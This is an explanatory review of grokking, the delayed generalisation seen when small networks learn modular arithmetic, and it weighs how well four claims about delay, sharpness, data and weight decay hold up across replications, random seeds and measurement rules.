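# Which features of grokking reproduce across studies, and which depend on the setup

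## What grokking is and the four claims made about it

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network learns to answer its training examples correctly while doing little better than chance on examples it has not seen. After a long stretch of further training in which nothing seems to improve, it begins to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*, using a word that the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein invented for a very deep kind of understanding. The discovery was partly luck, because someone on the team at OpenAI went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

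Grokking is now associated with four features: a long delay before the network generalises, a sharp rise in test accuracy when it does, a minimum amount of training data, and a speed-up from regularisation (methods that discourage a network from merely memorising). All four come from experiments on one small network, so they may be general properties of grokking or may depend on that network and how it was trained.

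### Training, testing and the usual tools

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match known answers. To find out whether the network has learned anything beyond those answers, researchers train it on one part of the data and test it on the rest. This held-out data is called the validation set or the test set in papers. A network generalises if it does well on both parts and has overfitted if it does well only on its training data.

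Training progress is measured by accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network's top-scoring answer is right. Loss, which training reduces, also depends on how strongly the network favours each answer. The usual loss for multiple-choice tasks is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. It is about 0.11 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, but never reaches zero. Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) note in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* that cross-entropy approaches its minimum only as the correct answer's score goes to infinity. Training with it therefore keeps enlarging the outputs after the network gets every training example right. The main alternative, squared error, penalises the squared distance between the outputs and fixed targets, such as 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so training stops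 changing the outputs once they reach those targets.

The optimiser is the method that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of training examples, finds the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, a variant that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to give each weight its own step size.

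Weight decay is the form of regularisation that matters most here. It pulls every weight steadily towards zero. For SGD with learning rate α and decay strength λ, one step is

new weight = (1 − αλ) × old weight − α × gradient of the loss.

Weight decay can be implemented in two ways. The coupled version adds a term to the gradient that pulls the weights toward zero, and the decoupled version shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are equivalent with SGD, but *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ with Adam. Adam rescales the gradient, including the decay term, so coupled decay pulls less on weights whose gradients are usually large. The paper's decoupled version, AdamW, shrinks all weights at the same rate.

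Training also involves chance, since the starting weights are random and the order of the data usually is too. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end quite differently, so a single training curve is weak evidence.

### The task: filling in a table

The standard test task is modular addition. Given a and b, the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by some number p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. With p = 5 there are 25 possible pairs, which fit in a small table. Here 15 pairs are training data, a training fraction of 60%, and question marks stand for the ten held-out pairs.

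| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

A network that has only memorised the 15 visible entries has to guess the rest, so it scores 100% on the training data and about 20% on the other entries. Once it has found the rule, it can fill in every missing entry correctly. For example, the entry for a = 3, b = 3 is 1, because 6 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. With p = 97, the value most papers use, the table has 97² = 9,409 entries and a guess is right about 1% of the time.

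The task is harder for the network than for the reader because the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes after 2, so the network has to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of many binary operations. It had two layers, a width of 128 and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. Most of the operations were arithmetic modulo 97, from addition, subtraction and division to polynomials such as x² + xy + y². Others came from S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects, where multiplying two reorderings means doing one after the other. In each run, they trained on a random fraction of the table and held out the rest.

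Their usual optimiser was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At these settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps. They ran each experiment with three seeds, except for the measurements of how training time depends on the amount of data, which used seven.

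Some operations were much harder to learn than others. Those that give the same answer when x and y are swapped, such as x + y, tended to need less data than close relatives that do not, such as x − y. In the small table above, for example, the visible entry for 1 + 0 reveals the hidden entry for 0 + 1. Power and colleagues suspected that the architecture was partly responsible, because a transformer can easily learn to ignore the order of its inputs. For x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised the training data but never generalised within the budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

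They also deliberately gave some of the training equations wrong answers. The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 of these did little harm to its performance on held-out pairs. The network therefore had more than enough capacity to memorise all the training data, and it could fit that data without finding the rule. This leaves open why it found the rule anyway.

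### The four claims

The delay made the paper famous. In a run on division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach that level and barely moved before step 100,000. The held-out loss got worse from about step 100 to about step 100,000. Standard advice, as in the University of Toronto's *Lecture 5* (2020), is to stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise. Applying that rule to the loss in this run would have ended training near the beginning, before any grokking occurred.

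A simple formula gives the length of the wait:

ΔT = T_grok − T_train

Here T_train is the first step at which accuracy on the training data reaches a set threshold, commonly 99%, and T_grok is the first step at which accuracy on the held-out data does. The exact thresholds differ between papers. For the division run, ΔT is nearly a million steps. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), which uses the formula in this form, gives a more ordinary case. Manir and Rupa trained a simpler kind of network, with two layers, on addition modulo 97. With one seed, it reached 99% on the training data at step 2,000 and on the held-out data at step 34,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Three more seeds, with nothing else changed, gave delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps. A fifth had not generalised by the end of the 400,000-step budget. Such a run is called censored, because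 its delay is known only to be longer than 398,000 steps. The grok-rate, the share of seeds that generalised within the budget, was four in five.

The claim that the rise is sharp is the vaguest of the four. Power and colleagues wrote that held-out accuracy "sometimes suddenly begins to increase" from chance towards perfection, so they did not claim that the rise is always sudden, and they gave no number for its sharpness. Their figures for the division run show only that the rise happened somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, so it could have taken up most of the run.

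The claim about data has much stronger quantitative support. For the product in S5, with between 25% and 30% of the table as training data, removing another 1% of the table increased the median number of steps needed to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40% to 50%. If that rate held from 30% down to 25%, the increases would compound to make the time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, got shorter with less data, so nearly all the extra time came after the network had fitted the training data. Power and colleagues saw a similar pattern on every task where they could get the network to generalise.

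With too little data, the network did not generalise before training ended. Later accounts describe this as a minimum training fraction. But because the time needed to generalise climbs so steeply as the data shrinks, any fixed training budget will produce a fraction below which the network seems not to generalise, whether or not a true minimum exists. A longer budget might lower that fraction.

The claim about regularisation comes from a comparison on S5, again with 100,000 steps per run. Power and colleagues tried Adam with and without weight decay, with several kinds of added noise, with different learning rates, and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the other interventions. A version that pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of towards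 zero also helped, but less. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains part, but not all, of the benefit.

That comparison measured how much data the network needed to generalize within a fixed training budget, not how long it took. The popular version of the claim, that weight decay makes grokking come sooner, is a reasonable inference, because a network that succeeds with less data in a fixed budget is probably also faster at a given amount of data. But the comparison did not test this directly.

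### What gets lost in retelling

Power and colleagues trained the network in their famous division run with plain Adam and no weight decay, and extended the budget to a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The best-known example of grokking therefore lacked the ingredient that many later accounts treat as essential. Quanta Magazine's article describes generalisation as winning out if the network trains with regularisation. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) credits the original paper with identifying weight decay as a key ingredient, which is a fair summary of the S5 comparison but easy to misread as saying that weight decay is required. Manir and Rupa go further and describe strong weight decay as required for reliable grokking with AdamW. That may be true of their setup, but the original division run generalised without weight decay after a very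 long wait.

Power and colleagues found that delayed generalisation was typical of all their operations only when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could generalise within the training budget. With more data, the training and held-out curves tended to move together. A replication that trains on most of the table and finds no delay is therefore consistent with the paper.

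The learning rate also had to lie within a window of about one order of magnitude for the network to generalise at all. A replication that changes the optimiser or the architecture but keeps the old learning rate may fail only because that rate is now outside the window, and the failure would reveal little about the change under study. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand small models on a related toy task and called grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears when model size, weight decay or the amount of data is not right.

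If grokking depends that much on the setup, the kind of evidence behind each claim matters a great deal. A review can show how often others have reported a feature, and repeated runs show how much it depends on the random seed. Finding its cause requires experiments that change one factor at a time. Image and language models provide a check beyond small tables, and in models simple enough to solve on paper, one can prove when a delay must occur. No single kind of evidence settles all four claims, so this report checks them against each kind in turn, starting with reviews, replications and repeated runs.

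## What a literature review, a direct replication and repeated runs show

### Counting papers

Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, gathered what researchers had reported in the four years after the original paper by Power and colleagues. They searched a database of academic papers for works that cite that paper and use "grokking" in the title or abstract, and had 241 after removing duplicates. They discarded the irrelevant ones, some on the abstract alone and others after skimming the text, and kept 45. They then followed references from those 45 to related work.

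The survey is good evidence that delayed generalisation occurs across different kinds of model and task. It lists 23 works on multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers), 14 on transformers and a handful on other models, including linear models and Gaussian processes, a statistical method rather than a neural network. Modular addition is the most common task, but researchers have also studied grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and small molecules.

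A literature review is poor evidence of how common delayed generalization is. Someone who trains a network on modular addition and sees training and held-out accuracy rise together has little reason to mention "grokking" in an abstract, so a search for that word will mostly find setups in which the delay appeared.

Bertolotti and Cazzola also sort the findings into a table of observations, with the works that report each one. These rows bear most directly on the claims about data and regularisation:

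| Observation | Works listed |
|---|---|
| Weight decay shortens the delay | 12 |
| Weight decay is necessary for generalisation | 3 |
| Weight decay is not necessary for generalisation | 8 |
| Dropout shortens the delay | 3 |
| More training data shortens the delay | 5 |
| More training data does not shorten the delay | 1 |

No row covers a minimum amount of data or the sharpness of the rise. Bertolotti and Cazzola include sharpness in their definition of grokking, describing its last phase as a sudden increase in test accuracy. In the run they use as an illustration, though, test accuracy stays flat for about 3,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then takes up to 4,000 more to reach its final level.

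The rows on necessity split eight to three against weight decay being necessary, but both groups of papers can be right. A paper that finds weight decay necessary has shown only that a particular network did not generalise without it before training stopped. The networks that did generalise without it were often different ones, trained on different tasks. A single sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that grokking in general requires weight decay, and the original division run already provides one.

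The disagreement about data may have a similar cause. In the one work listed as finding no benefit from more data, transformers were trained to combine facts, such as who someone's wife is and when she was born. Adding facts can add new combinations, so a larger training set doesn't necessarily cover a larger share of the task. In modular addition, the table has a fixed size, so more data always covers more of it.

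Results can differ even within one paper. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) found that some weight decay sped up generalisation considerably in a transformer but not in their simpler toy model. They suspected that the size of the vectors representing the symbols explained the difference.

Several research groups also appear in the tally two or three times, so the works are not independent. The tally gives no effect sizes, numbers of seeds or training budgets, and a few references point to the wrong paper. One entry counted in favour of both weight decay and more data is a general study of loss landscapes, probably cited by mistake instead of a paper by Liu and colleagues. Bertolotti and Cazzola also credit Beck and colleagues with Prieto and colleagues' work on softmax collapse, a rounding failure that can stop a network from learning. They warn that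 the observations come from different contexts and may not be directly comparable.

### Replicating the four-phase diagram

A direct replication avoids the problem of different contexts by keeping the setup the same. The best example concerns a diagram that Liu and colleagues made to find out which training settings produce the delay. They trained networks over a grid of settings and sorted the runs into four phases by when each run first passed 90% accuracy on the two parts of the data.

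| Phase | Passes 90% on training data within 100,000 steps | Passes 90% on held-out data within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Most of the diagrams come from the toy model. It gives each number a trainable vector, adds the vectors for a and b, and feeds the sum to a small network, the decoder, which produces the answer. The main task was ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 examples if a + b and b + a count as one. Liu and colleagues trained on 45 and held out 10, so a run had to get all 10 held-out sums right to exceed 90% accuracy.

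Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and mapped the resulting phases. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation on the map. Memorisation occurred when the decoder learned quickly and the embedding vectors learned slowly. They considered grokking an undesirable phase caused by badly tuned settings, and they could eliminate it by changing those settings. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, heavy dropout removed the delay, and the model generalised before step 1,000.

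Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) repeated the experiments on the toy model and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*. Their diagrams for the toy model matched the originals. On MNIST they saw similar behaviour, and they found an extra area of memorisation by trying a wider range of settings. The paper appeared in *ReScience C*, a journal for replications.

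Shabalin and colleagues could not have done the replication from the paper alone, because it did not state the toy model's activation function (the nonlinear function inside each unit) or the batch size for MNIST. Liu and colleagues had ticked "yes" on a checklist that asked whether they specified all training details. Shabalin and colleagues found no public code, so they wrote to Liu and colleagues, who quickly sent theirs. They used it only to look up settings. Two separately written programs therefore produced the same map for the toy model, which is fairly strong evidence for that result. The replication deliberately used the original activation function, so it does not show whether the map would hold with a different one.

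The replication also used only about 125 hours of GPU time in total. An MNIST run took about 100,000 steps and half an hour, so this was enough for at most 250 such runs, which left little time to repeat each point on a map with many seeds.

Shabalin and colleagues object mainly to the label "memorisation". They argue that the region Liu and colleagues marked as memorisation on MNIST is really grokking with an even longer delay. This is plausible because the definition depends on a cutoff at 100,000 steps, so a run that would have generalised at step 101,000 counts as memorisation. So would the division run that made grokking famous, because its held-out accuracy barely moved before step 100,000. The border between the two regions therefore depends partly on the training budget, and longer training could move it. The diagram can't establish that any setting memorises for ever.

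The border between grokking and comprehension also depends on the definition. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) keeps the four names but classifies a run as comprehension if held-out accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. A run that had 60% held-out accuracy at that point but needed another 20,000 steps to get close to 100% would be comprehension by this rule and grokking by Liu and colleagues' rule. A run whose held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 100% within 500 steps of fitting its training data would be grokking by the newer rule and comprehension by Liu and colleagues' rule.

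The map also changes with the task. In the same 2026 paper, for the operation x^y modulo m, the area of memorisation shrinks and then disappears as m grows from 97 to 1,997. Grokking appears mainly at intermediate values. A study that finds no grokking at a particular learning rate and weight decay may therefore be consistent with an earlier map for a smaller m, even if that map shows grokking at the same point.

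### Repeating the same run

Even with identical settings, a replication can fail because of the seed. Pearce and colleagues trained nine models at every setting because they found training noisy. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained each size of transformer with ten seeds and counted a size as consistently grokking only if all ten runs showed a delay. On division modulo 197 and 199, with half the table as training data, no size they tried met that standard. At every size, at least one of the ten runs generalised without a delay or showed no clear delay.

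Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used far more seeds, up to 300 per condition. This was feasible because the network was a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. The main task was addition modulo 10, and Ootani counted a run as a success if its held-out accuracy reached 70% at any point.

The most striking experiments changed only the rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Splitting a calculation between several threads, or parallel workers, also changes the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow over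 thousands of training steps because each step builds on the last.

Ootani compared one CPU thread with four, and then a CPU with a GPU. The two runs in each pair used the same seed, so their data and starting weights were identical.

| Change | Seeds | Successes before | Successes after | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 CPU threads | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 (28 gained, 21 lost) |
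| CPU to GPU | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 (9 gained, 10 lost) |

Using four threads instead of one changed the results for some seeds greatly. The best held-out accuracy fell from 80% to zero for seed 57 and rose from 25% to 100% for seed 132. Four and sixteen threads gave exactly the same results on every seed, because at this size the processor adds the numbers in the same order in both cases.

The overall success rate hardly changed. Ootani checked this with McNemar's test, which uses only the seeds whose outcome changed and tests whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. They split 28 to 21, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.39). A real effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the change from one thread to four runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7, and a 7-point rise would be large relative to a success rate of 25%.

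Switching the thread count changed 49 of 300 outcomes. Drawing new seeds would have changed about 115 by chance, so the seed still had considerable influence on the result. Ootani observed 19 changes in 100 when moving from CPU to GPU, not far below the 25 or so expected from new seeds. The estimate is rough with only 100 seeds, but it suggests that changing the machine affected the outcome nearly as much as changing the seed.

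Ootani also describes three conclusions from earlier runs that did not hold up. A harder task, which combined two products and a sum, seemed to be beyond the network. Changing the thread count seemed to cut performance from 95% to 55%, and moving to a GPU seemed to cut it from 95% to 45%. The two hardware effects vanished when Ootani compared many paired seeds. Ootani attributes all three mistakes to the choice of seed, but the network had failed the harder task with all ten seeds tested. More data or stronger weight decay showed that the network could learn the task, while testing more seeds at the old settings might well have confirmed the original conclusion.

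### How far the seed results carry over

It is doubtful whether Ootani's runs show grokking in the usual sense. In the curves printed for a weight decay of 0.1, training loss and held-out loss both stay at chance level for a few hundred epochs, then fall at nearly the same time. Training accuracy leads held-out accuracy only briefly and by a small margin. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as comprehension after a slow start. The success rates therefore measure whether a network generalises in time, but give very little information about how far generalisation lags behind memorisation.

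The same curves give some support to the claim of a sharp rise. Held-out accuracy climbs steeply in each run, but the climb comes anywhere from about epoch 320 to about epoch 760, depending on the seed. An average of the ten curves would therefore look gradual.

The training limit was also short. With 80 training pairs and 16 pairs per step, an epoch is five steps, so the usual limit of 1,200 to 1,500 epochs is only 6,000 to 7,500 steps. Most of the original experiments ran for 100,000 steps. Some of Ootani's failed runs may have succeeded with more training, and some of the 49 changed outcomes may be runs where success moved from before the limit to after it, or the reverse.

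The test set is also very small. Addition modulo 10 has only 100 pairs, and Ootani trained on 80% of them in the weight-decay experiments on this task, which leaves 20 for testing. The accuracies reported for individual seeds in the thread experiment are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test set of 20 there as well. With 20 test pairs, the 70% threshold is 14 correct answers, so a single answer can decide whether a run counts as a success.

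Symmetry is a more serious concern than lucky guessing, which would get only about two of the 20 right. When 80% of the pairs are training data, about 73% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set (3 + 4 mirrors 4 + 3). A network that memorised the training pairs and learned only that order does not matter would therefore score about 75% on average, including lucky guesses, and pass Ootani's threshold without having learned to add.

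Ootani repeated the analysis with thresholds of 60% and 80%. Across the three thresholds, changing the thread count altered 45 to 62 outcomes out of 300, and moving to a GPU altered 8 to 23 out of 100. Outcomes were fragile at every threshold, but how fragile is uncertain, especially for the move to a GPU.

Every run also began from the same weights, taken from a network already trained on a small amount of web text, so the seed determined only which pairs were used for training and in what order. In Manir and Rupa's study of addition modulo 97, all runs shared one split of the data and used the whole training set at every step, so the seed determined the starting weights instead. The delays of their two-layer network still varied at least tenfold. The two studies suggest that random differences in the training data and in the starting weights can each change the delay greatly.

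### What to do with runs that fail

Failed runs make averages hard to interpret, as in Manir and Rupa's results on depth. Besides the five two-layer runs that illustrated the delay formula, they trained an eight-layer network with five seeds and the same limit of 400,000 steps. The delays below are in thousands of steps, and "over 398" marks a failed run.

| Layers | Delays, shortest first | Mean without failures | Median with failures |
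|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, 26, 32, 210, over 398 | 72 | 32 |
| 8 | 24, 28, 48, over 398, over 398 | 33 | 48 |

Manir and Rupa leave failed runs out of the mean and report their number separately. By that mean, the eight-layer network generalises in less than half the time the two-layer network takes. But leaving out failures removes the slowest runs, and the eight-layer network had more failures. The median can include failed runs, because calculating it requires only that they took longer than the middle run. With them included, the two-layer network has the shorter median time.

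The mean without failures also depends on the step budget, and a smaller budget can lower it. Had Manir and Rupa stopped at step 100,000, the two-layer run with a delay of 210,000 steps would have been excluded as a failure. The two-layer mean would then have fallen from 72,000 steps to 26,000, below the eight-layer network's 33,000.

Giving each failed run the shortest delay it could have had results in mean delays of at least 137,000 steps for two layers and 179,000 for eight. This does not solve the problem, because both figures are only lower limits. The order would change again if the failed two-layer run needed a few hundred thousand steps more than the others.

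Song and Ye also discard unfinished runs when they average training times. For the delay, they use the shortest one among the ten seeds. This suits their aim of finding the network sizes at which every run shows a delay, but it is a poor guide to a typical run, and adding seeds can only shorten it. In the depth experiment, this measure would narrowly favour two layers, with 20,000 steps against 24,000.

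Means over a few seeds are unstable. At one setting, Manir and Rupa's transformer had a mean delay of 24,000 steps with three seeds and 50,800 with five. The depth experiment used only five seeds per network, and its two networks also differ in width and design. When every two-layer run is compared with every eight-layer run, the two-layer network is faster in 14 of the 25 pairings and the eight-layer network in 9. In the other two, both runs failed. This split is too close to even to show which network generalises sooner.

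## How the delay and the sharpness of the rise are measured

The measured length of a delay depends on the rule for deciding when a network has fitted its training data and when it has generalised. Papers on grokking use many such rules, and some count a run as grokking without requiring any delay. There is hardly any convention for measuring sharpness, and researchers often judge it by eye from a plot.

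### The choice of cutoff

Manir and Rupa use a cutoff of 99% accuracy on both the training and held-out data, while Song and Ye use 99% on the training data and 98% on the held-out data. The held-out cutoff is 95% in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), 90% in Truong's *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), and 50% in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026). *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) has the strictest rule, measuring the delay from the first time training accuracy reaches 100% to the first time held-out accuracy does.

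The right cutoff partly depends on the task. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses a grammar test with two possible answers, where guessing scores 50%. Its main cutoff is 80%, which is well above guessing, but the models can reach it during the training period studied.

One of Manir and Rupa's runs on addition modulo 97 shows how much the measurement rule can matter. Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000. Held-out accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps, passed 99% at step 33,000 and was 99.35% when training ended at step 400,000.

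| Rule | Used by | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| First 99% on both parts of the data | Manir and Rupa | Delay of 32,000 steps |
| First 100% on both parts | *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* | No generalisation within the budget |
| Held-out accuracy under 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%, and both at least 95% at the end | *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* | Grokking, with no length given |
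| Best held-out accuracy of at least 70% | Ootani | Success, with or without a delay |

The run had 7,527 held-out pairs, so an accuracy of 99.35% means about 49 mistakes. A cutoff of 99.5% would allow at most 37. A difference of about 12 pairs therefore determines whether the run is recorded as having a delay of 32,000 steps or as censored.

When validation accuracy rises slowly, a low cutoff can give a much shorter delay than a high one. For the division run by Power and colleagues, a cutoff just above chance would give a delay of about 100,000 steps, and a cutoff of 99% gives nearly ten times as much. If the rise is steep, all cutoffs give similar delays.

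The threshold for success can also change which setting looks better. When Ootani recalculated success rates with a stricter threshold of 80%, the rate fell from 90% to 70% at a weight decay of 0.1 and from 27% to 17% at 0.01, but stayed at 20% without weight decay. A weight decay of 0.01 therefore looks slightly better than none under the original threshold and slightly worse under the stricter one, although both differences are small enough to be chance.

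### Using the loss, and requiring a delay

Some researchers use loss instead of accuracy to time events. This may make little difference for the training data. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), defining memorisation as a training loss below 0.01 instead of 99% training accuracy changed its measured time by at most 20 steps.

The choice of measure matters more when the task is to predict a number, because there is no natural cutoff for counting a prediction as correct. Researchers can set one by counting a prediction f(x) as correct when |f(x) − y| ≤ θ, where y is the true value and θ is a tolerance they choose. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) applies this to a model trained to imitate another model. Accuracy curves from the same training run show apparent grokking for some values of θ but not others.

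Rules also differ on how long a delay has to be. Song and Ye count any delay above zero, even a single epoch, whereas Liu and colleagues required 1,000 steps. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) separates grokking from early generalisation with a cutoff on the step at which held-out accuracy first passes 99%. Runs with a weight decay of 1 passed 99% at step 3,398 on average and count as grokking, while runs with a weight decay of 2 passed it by step 1,528 on average and do not. The cutoff falls in a clear gap between the two groups, but it was chosen after the results were known. It also does not take into account when each network fitted its training data, so it does not measure a delay.

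*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) treats grokking as a matter of degree. A run shows more grokking if the delay is longer, the fit to the training data is closer to perfect, and the jump in test performance is more abrupt. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but a run can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

### How often accuracy is logged

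Manir and Rupa give two sets of times for the same seed and settings. In their plot, the network fits the training data at step 1,000 and generalises at step 33,000. In their table, these steps are 2,000 and 34,000. All the times in their tables are multiples of 2,000, so the difference probably arises because they checked accuracy only every 2,000 steps for the table. The delay is 32,000 steps either way, but that is 32 times the time needed to fit the training data according to the plot and 16 times according to the table.

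At high learning rates, noise can make accuracy swing above and below the cutoff, and a rule based on the first crossing will count a brief spike as generalisation. More frequent checks catch more of these spikes, which makes the delay look shorter. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) therefore requires at least 98% accuracy at three checks in a row.

### A plateau "near chance"

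The 19.9% plateau that Manir and Rupa describe as near chance is well above it, because chance is about 1% with 97 possible answers. The network got around 1,500 held-out pairs right, while guessing would get fewer than 80.

Mirror-image pairs can explain nearly all of Manir and Rupa's score, and may also have inflated Ootani's scores. The network adds the vectors for a and b before it does anything else, so memorising the answer to (a, b) also gives it the answer to (b, a). With 20% of the table as training data, a network that had learned nothing else would score about 20%, almost exactly what Manir and Rupa found.

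The plateau is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but chance is the wrong baseline for it. Dating generalisation from the first score clearly above chance would show no delay in this run. The 50% rule in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* could also miss a delay. If such a network trained on 60% of an addition table, memorisation alone would give it about 60% accuracy on the held-out pairs, and the rule would classify a run with a long delay as comprehension. That paper's own task, x^y, avoids the problem because swapping x and y usually changes the answer.

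### Why a rise can look sudden

The plot that made grokking famous has a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. The rise in the division run, from about step 100,000 to about step 1,000,000, fills only the last sixth of the width between step 1 and step 1,000,000. On a linear axis, it would fill about 90%.

A logarithmic step axis makes the wait look longer relative to the rise than it was. The model fits the training data at about step 1,000 and first shows signs of generalising at about step 100,000. This wait spans two factors of ten and the rise spans one, so the wait looks twice as long as the rise. In actual steps, the rise may have been nine times as long as the wait.

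Accuracy can also make gradual change look sudden. A pair's margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers, and accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. Suppose the margins average −10 at the start and all rise by one point every 1,000 steps, with each margin within half a point of the average. Accuracy then stays at zero for 9,500 steps and goes from 0% to 100% over the next 1,000, although the margins rise at the same speed throughout. If the margins were instead spread up to five points either side of the average, accuracy would rise from step 5,000 to step 15,000.

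Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, state this as a formula. Let Λ measure how strongly the network can express a pattern that the task requires. If Λ only grows and each held-out example switches from wrong to right once, at its own threshold, then

accuracy at Λ = share of held-out examples whose threshold is below Λ.

Accuracy rises sharply if the thresholds lie close together, even when Λ grows smoothly. The theory does not predict how close together the thresholds will be, because it follows a single pattern and not the individual margins. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) likewise found that in linear models, whose loss falls smoothly, the sharp rise can be an artifact of how accuracy is defined.

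The accuracy threshold cannot explain every case, though. In Ootani's runs, held-out loss stayed at the level of guessing for hundreds of epochs and then fell sharply. If the margins had been climbing steadily from well below zero, the loss would have fallen steadily too, because cross-entropy on a wrong answer is at least as large as the amount by which the margin is below zero. Either the model made little progress before the drop, or something besides the accuracy threshold hid its progress.

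### Progress during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found hidden progress by working out how a trained network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. The network learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add numbers by adding their angles.

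The network relied on waves of five key frequencies. For each frequency w, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). Each w is a multiple of 2π/113, so the score is largest when c is the correct remainder. The waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier stages of training and measured how much of this method was already in place. At each stage they took the network's scores for all 113 × 113 pairs and used a Fourier transform to split them into waves. They calculated two losses from the result:

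- **Restricted loss** keeps the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, plus a constant, and removes everything else. It falls as the wave method gets better at the task.
- **Excluded loss** removes only the key frequencies and uses the training data. It rises as the network comes to rely on the wave method for answers it had previously memorised.

The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 epochs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and held-out loss stayed flat, but restricted loss started to fall and excluded loss rose. The wave method was therefore developing throughout a plateau of about 8,000 epochs. Held-out loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, which had been hiding the wave method's progress.

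This is strong evidence that the network was changing gradually before its held-out performance improved. The rate of change varied, however. The restricted loss changes slope when grokking begins, and the total size of the weights drops more sharply in the last phase. Computing the two measures also requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a new run would grok.

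### Changes after the rise

Truong examined what happens afterwards, using the effective rank of the vectors that represent the numbers. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions the vectors use. If pᵢ is the share of their total squared size that lies along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The effective number of directions is 1 if everything lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. A low value suggests a simple representation, but the value measured when the network generalises does not necessarily reflect the complexity of the solution.

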